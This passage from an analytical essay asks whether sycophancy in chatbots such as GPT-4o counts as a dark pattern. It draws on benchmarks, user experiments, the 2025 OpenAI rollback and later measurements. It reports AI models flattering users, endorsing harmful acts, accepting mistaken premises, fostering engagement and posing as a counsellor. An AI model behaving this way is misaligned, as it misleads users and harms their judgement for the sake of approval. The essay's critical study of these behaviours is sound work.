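Other definitions don't depend on the designer's intent. *Dark Haptics* (2025) quotes a classification of 65 dark patterns, which covers any design choice that impairs a user's ability to make informed choices "regardless of the designer's intent". *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) compares a feature with its standard version. The feature is dark if it lacks some standard functions and the difference benefits the product's owner at the user's expense.

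Shi and colleagues adapt the term "dark pattern" to chatbots. They include manipulative or deceptive conversational strategies "whether intentionally designed or emergent", because outsiders often cannot tell which they are. They say the defining property of a dark pattern is that it predictably steers users away from their own interests.

The definitions give different verdicts on Goedecke's button and on OpenAI's conduct:

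| What the definition requires | Broken unsubscribe button | Training on thumbs ratings | Launch despite testers' doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead (*DECEPTICON*) | No | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |
| Knowledge that users are confused or manipulated (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | Only if the owner knows and leaves it broken | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A missing function that benefits the owner (*Beyond Dark Patterns*) | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI benefited | Yes, if OpenAI benefited |
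| A design choice that impairs informed choice (classification in *Dark Haptics*) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative conversation, intended or not (Shi and colleagues) | No, because it involves no conversation | Yes | Yes |

The button is an awkward example for Goedecke. Only the comparison with a standard feature clearly covers it, since the customer cannot leave and the owner keeps collecting the fee. Even the classification that disregards intent refers to design choices, and a fault is hardly a choice. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of shopping websites, mentions a separate term, "antipatterns", for interface designs with unintentional side effects on users' behaviour. That term suits the button better, though a fault is barely a design. If Goedecke heard that the button was broken and left it that way for months, many people would call it a dark pattern, but by then he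 would know how it affected customers.

The training itself would have been a better example for him to use. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, and this led to flattery even though flattery wasn't the aim. The result was fairly predictable, since OpenAI had already discussed the risk and could have read Williams and colleagues' results. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy supplies the standard that *Beyond Dark Patterns* calls for, and the update didn't meet it. It is less clear whether OpenAI benefited, because the update did well in A/B tests but OpenAI soon had to withdraw it, which was embarrassing.

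The launch was a more conscious decision. OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts, but none of them had named sycophancy. OpenAI took a risk without knowing quite what it was, which is careless but falls short of knowingly manipulating people.

The case that OpenAI acted knowingly is stronger for the milder flattery that came before, since by then the company knew of the risk and still did not test for it before launches. VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* warns that pursuing profit and engagement may lead developers to "introduce or tolerate" such behaviour. "Tolerate" seems to describe what OpenAI did before April 2025.

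### Whether users care about intent

Goedecke's point about the button depends on users not caring whether a harmful design is deliberate. The study by Shi and colleagues offers some evidence. They started with dark patterns from earlier research, checked them against 482 incidents in two public databases of AI failures, and settled on eleven types. For each type, they wrote a scenario in which a chatbot gives two replies to the same request, one manipulative and one neutral. They discussed all eleven scenarios in video interviews with 34 people, who did not know that one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. They first asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

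Two scenarios closely resemble examples in Goedecke's essay. In one, the chatbot makes a flattering guess at the user's IQ. Of the 34 participants, 17 found this manipulative, compared with 31 for a reply with product recommendations slipped in. One participant, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would assume the chatbot was right to put her in the top 1–2%.

In the other, a user announces that they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot praises their courage. One participant found the praise "heart-warming". Then she read the neutral reply, which advised speaking to a doctor, and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" ChatGPT users normally have no neutral reply for comparison, so they may miss flattery more often than the study's participants did.

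The overall recognition figures are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, or 82.9%, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer had explained the pattern.

In 18.4% of those 310 cases, participants preferred the manipulative reply anyway. For flattery, the figure was 32% (8 of 25). One participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Such preferences are a problem for Goedecke's definition. He could answer that these participants might regret their choice later, but the study did not follow up with them.

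Intent mattered to participants when they assigned blame. Many of those who considered a reply deceptive blamed deliberate design choices. A few suspected nobody had planned it and were reluctant to blame anyone. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave a flattering guess at the user's IQ, 6 people held the user responsible for believing it.

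Goedecke is surely right that a customer who cannot unsubscribe is equally stuck whether or not the fault is deliberate. But people who have been misled may still want to know whether someone meant to mislead them. The evidence is thin, since the participants were all under 30 and were judging short written scenarios, not their own experiences.

### Whether sycophancy was the first

Before the essay's title called sycophancy the "first" LLM dark pattern, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) had already measured it as one of six. The others were bias towards the developer's own brand, user retention, posing as human, generating harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the sense of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. *DarkBench* also cites a 2023 study that found dark patterns in users' complaints about chatbots.

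To build the benchmark, Kran and colleagues wrote prompts meant to provoke each behaviour, used language models to generate more of them, and reviewed the results. They gave 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies and collected 9,240 replies. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to check every reply for the dark pattern being tested.

Sycophancy was the rarest of the six categories. It appeared in 13% of replies on average, ranging from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 16%. User retention appeared in 77% of replies on average and in 84% of GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o version tested predated the April 25 update. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and the gap between sycophancy and user retention may partly reflect how provocative their prompts were.

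The categories also split what Goedecke calls sycophancy. Kran and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it is even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's beliefs, for example by encouraging someone's doubts about climate change. They define user retention as fostering a sense of friendship, including by ingratiating the chatbot with the user, which could easily cover an inflated guess at someone's IQ. But the benchmark examines only the wording of replies, not whether anyone stays longer, so even the 84% is not the evidence on engagement that the essay lacked.

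Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but a model's replies cannot settle the dispute over intent because they don't show whether anyone designed it to behave that way. A model might favour its developer's products because its training data did.

Sycophancy, then, was not the first dark pattern researchers identified in language models. Goedecke's title is easier to defend if "first" means the first to cause a public scandal.

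## What happened to the essay's predictions in 2025 and 2026

Later evidence can test three predictions in Goedecke's essay: that ordinary users like being flattered, that commercial incentives would keep pushing AI companies towards engagement, and that flattery would become harder to notice as companies got better at it.

### Whether ordinary users like flattery

Goedecke could only guess at this in April 2025. That October, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. *Science* published an expanded version under the same title in March 2026, with a figure of 49% (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

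On requests for everyday advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, while the human rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. The headline figure is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be in percentage points. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority for a typical model.

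Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how flattery affects people. The 2025 version had reported two of them, with 1,604 people. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite.

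People who received the flattering replies rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Yet they rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the model 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

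This is good support for Goedecke's guess, but the comparison favored the flattering model because the alternative was a model that blamed the user. There was no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect people's dislike of being blamed. The figure is also based on stated intentions, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone came back.

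Goedecke contrasted the "average unsophisticated ChatGPT user" with engineers who see through praise. The experiments give little support to that contrast. Several traits, including how much people used AI, affected how they rated the models, but none significantly changed how strongly they preferred flattery.

Such preferences could enter models through preference training. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined datasets of paired answers that developers use for this training. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers also avoided clear guidance slightly more often (58% compared with 54%). These differences are small, but training can amplify them.

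Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, testing a copy of each model from every stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% during a later stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

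Those models learned from fixed datasets, not from the ratings of a live product's users, so the result doesn't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a cause of the April 25 update's sycophancy. It does suggest that the milder flattery people had mocked for months beforehand could have come from the example answers that developers chose. Goedecke had mentioned fine-tuning on examples as part of making a model "want to please the user", but his explanation of how this happens relied on ratings.

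### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Some were so attached to the model that they protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model.

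The protesters wanted more than compliments. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% a reliance on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, and some found GPT-5 less creative. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found a similar mix of concerns, including complaints about how OpenAI had made its decisions.

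The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since people had to select it and many may not have had access. Even so, the protests are evidence of strong feeling in a small group. The experiments, which found a modest preference, are better evidence about ordinary users.

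### Return visits and the choice of the April 25 update

OpenAI's post-mortems had left open whether engagement, as distinct from users' approval of single answers, played any part in the April 25 update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published in November 2025, describes how the company chose the update. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

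By then, return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking how often people used the product, despite some resistance from researchers who did not see why it mattered.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before launch and found it too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

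This is hard to reconcile with the second post-mortem, in which OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Perhaps the company did not count a Slack discussion as testing. But if the *Times* has the order of events right, OpenAI's specialists had identified the problem before the launch. That would bring the decision to launch closer to knowingly manipulating users, which is enough to meet Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of a dark pattern.

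The investigation also supports Goedecke's suspicion that the rollback would leave some flattery in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

So return visits helped OpenAI choose between finished models, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that it trained any model to increase them. OpenAI's teams found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, which reflects approval rather than return visits. The reporting also does not establish that flattery brought people back, since work on memory, science and coding also went into HH. The reporters give no figure for the increase in return visits, and their sources for it are anonymous. Still, their account fits the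 experiments, in which people who had been flattered said they were more likely to return.

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success but kept return visits. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company trying to maximise time spent would be unlikely to want. The statement is good evidence that return visits mattered to OpenAI, but it can't show how much they mattered when they conflicted with a user's interests.

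Events in October suggest that engagement metrics still mattered a good deal at OpenAI. Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal gave staff a reason to favour whichever version brought people back more often, though attracting new users would also help meet it. HH had won its A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it.

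OpenAI was also under pressure to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and OpenAI made it the default even though some users found it cold. As a compromise, the company then let users choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", and later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Goedecke had predicted "some kind of 'friendliness' slider" in April and thought it wouldn't change the incentives.

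OpenAI still had an incentive to bring users back after the rollback, as Goedecke predicted, but this did not lead to steadily more flattery. The company moved away from flattery in August 2025, partly returned to it in October, and moved away again when it retired GPT-4o.

### Consumer companies and developer companies

By July 2025 Goedecke thought it was wrong to call such failures simple mistakes when they were also profitable. *The case for regulating AI companions* attributed GPT-4o's remaining sycophancy to its audience. GPT-4o was the free default for people who were new to AI or wanted to chat, and flattery made it more appealing to them. Flattery would have made o3 less useful, because o3 was for professionals who wanted help with code or research. Goedecke applied the same reasoning to companies, arguing that OpenAI had a "massive financial incentive" to flatter, as long as the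 backlash was not too obvious, whereas Anthropic and Google served mainly developers and did not have this problem.

The benchmark results only partly fit this division. In *ELEPHANT*, which compares models with human advisers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the 11 models, as Goedecke would expect. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet validated people asking for advice almost as often as GPT-4o did, and more often than GPT-5. The same company can also serve both kinds of customer, since people who use Claude for code may also ask it about their marriage.

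His larger worry in July was xAI, whose Grok chatbot had just gained "companions", including a flirtatious anime character. In April he had assumed major AI companies would leave such products to sites like Character.AI. He now feared a race to the bottom, because a large company can train directly on users' behaviour at a scale small ones cannot. He concluded that governments should probably regulate AI companions, much as they use building codes to stop builders from skipping safety measures.

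He also guessed that OpenAI would follow if Grok's companions proved valuable. In October OpenAI said it would soon allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it was still working on a version for over-18s. That is a step in the direction he predicted, though the *Times* report doesn't link it to xAI.

Goedecke's view of memory also shifted. In April he thought it gave companies a reason to train models to flatter users. In July he wrote that memory itself could make sycophancy much worse for users who were already losing touch with reality, which is closer to what OpenAI had said.

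### Whether flattery became harder to notice

In 2026 Goedecke gave up the idea that professional users were safe from sycophancy. He wrote in *Advanced AI sycophancy* that he did not know whether the newest models were less sycophantic overall. He suspected that they had become better at flattering "smart, neurotic information workers", who find open praise distasteful and like to think that they welcome criticism. A model can please them much more with a serious-sounding objection that they can answer by clarifying their idea than with a devastating one.

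His evidence is someone else's illustration and his own experience with drafts. When he ordered an argument A, B, C, a model would sometimes suggest B, A, C. When he reordered it and showed the draft to a new instance of the same model, it would sometimes praise the draft and suggest A, B, C. He took this as superficial pushback that he could "either smugly ignore or happily accept".

A more ordinary explanation is that a model usually finds something to change when asked for feedback. If two orders are about equally good, it may well suggest the one it hasn't been shown. The second instance also couldn't know what the first had advised. The anecdote shows that some of the feedback was worthless, but not that it was flattering.

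Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published in April 2026, reported a much larger measurement. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

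Anthropic then built training scenarios from the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy in conversations about relationships. On a deliberately difficult test that involved continuing real conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because the models also differed in other ways. In one example, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer, while the newer Mythos Preview declined to guess.

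These figures suggest that obvious flattery is fairly uncommon in Claude and falling, at least by Anthropic's own measure. They are weak evidence about the kind Goedecke had in mind, because the grading criteria included willingness to push back, and a model that made mild, easily answered objections might score well.

*ELEPHANT* offers better evidence that some flattery has become less visible. It measures three behaviours separately: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding clear guidance, and accepting the user's premises without question. The table compares GPT-5 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Scores are percentage points above the human rate, except in the last row, where the baseline is 50%.

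| Behaviour | Type of prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Requests for advice | 56 | 44 |
| Validation | Posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 76 | 45 |
| Avoiding clear guidance | Requests for advice | 78 | 32 |
| Avoiding clear guidance | Posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 87 | 25 |
| Accepting premises | Requests for advice | 34 | 22 |
| Accepting premises | Posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 34 | 41 |
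| Accepting premises | Statements containing doubtful assumptions | 34 | 45 |

GPT-5 validated people less and gave them clearer guidance, which agrees with OpenAI's own finding that it was less sycophantic. But on two of the three kinds of prompt it was more likely to accept the user's assumptions. Accepting assumptions is probably the hardest of the three behaviours for users to notice, because a reply that leaves a mistaken premise unchallenged looks normal, unlike open reassurance such as "you're right to feel this way".

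The pattern fits Goedecke's prediction but not his explanation for it. If companies were learning to flatter more subtly because users rewarded it, the preferred answers in the preference datasets should have accepted users' premises more often than the rejected answers did. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference. OpenAI may instead have trained away the behaviours it was measuring and missed the tendency to accept users' premises.

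People also seem to be bad at noticing flattery when it isn't gushing. In the *Science* experiments, participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment that varied the tone of the replies, a neutral, machine-like endorsement distorted people's judgement of the dispute about as much as a warm one.

Comparing all these numbers directly is risky. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers used "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranks it as the least. Anthropic's 9% and the 51% for Reddit posts in *Science* are also hard to compare. Anthropic graded ordinary conversations, most of which probably gave Claude little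 occasion to flatter anyone, while the Reddit posts were all cases where other people had already judged the poster to be at fault.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 94% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts reliably recognised open flattery as sycophancy, but disagreed about whether softening feedback and avoiding criticism counted. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that openly go along with a user's factual or logical errors. Only one covered models that quietly affirm a user's competence by lowering their standards or adapting their feedback, which is close to what Goedecke describes.

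A fairly simple experiment could test his suspicion. Before the April essay, he had advised people to avoid the model's praise by telling it that someone else had written their work. Researchers could submit each draft twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and have experts judge the model's objections without knowing which version they were responding to. If models regularly raised more serious objections when the draft was presented as a stranger's, Goedecke would have stronger evidence than an anecdote.
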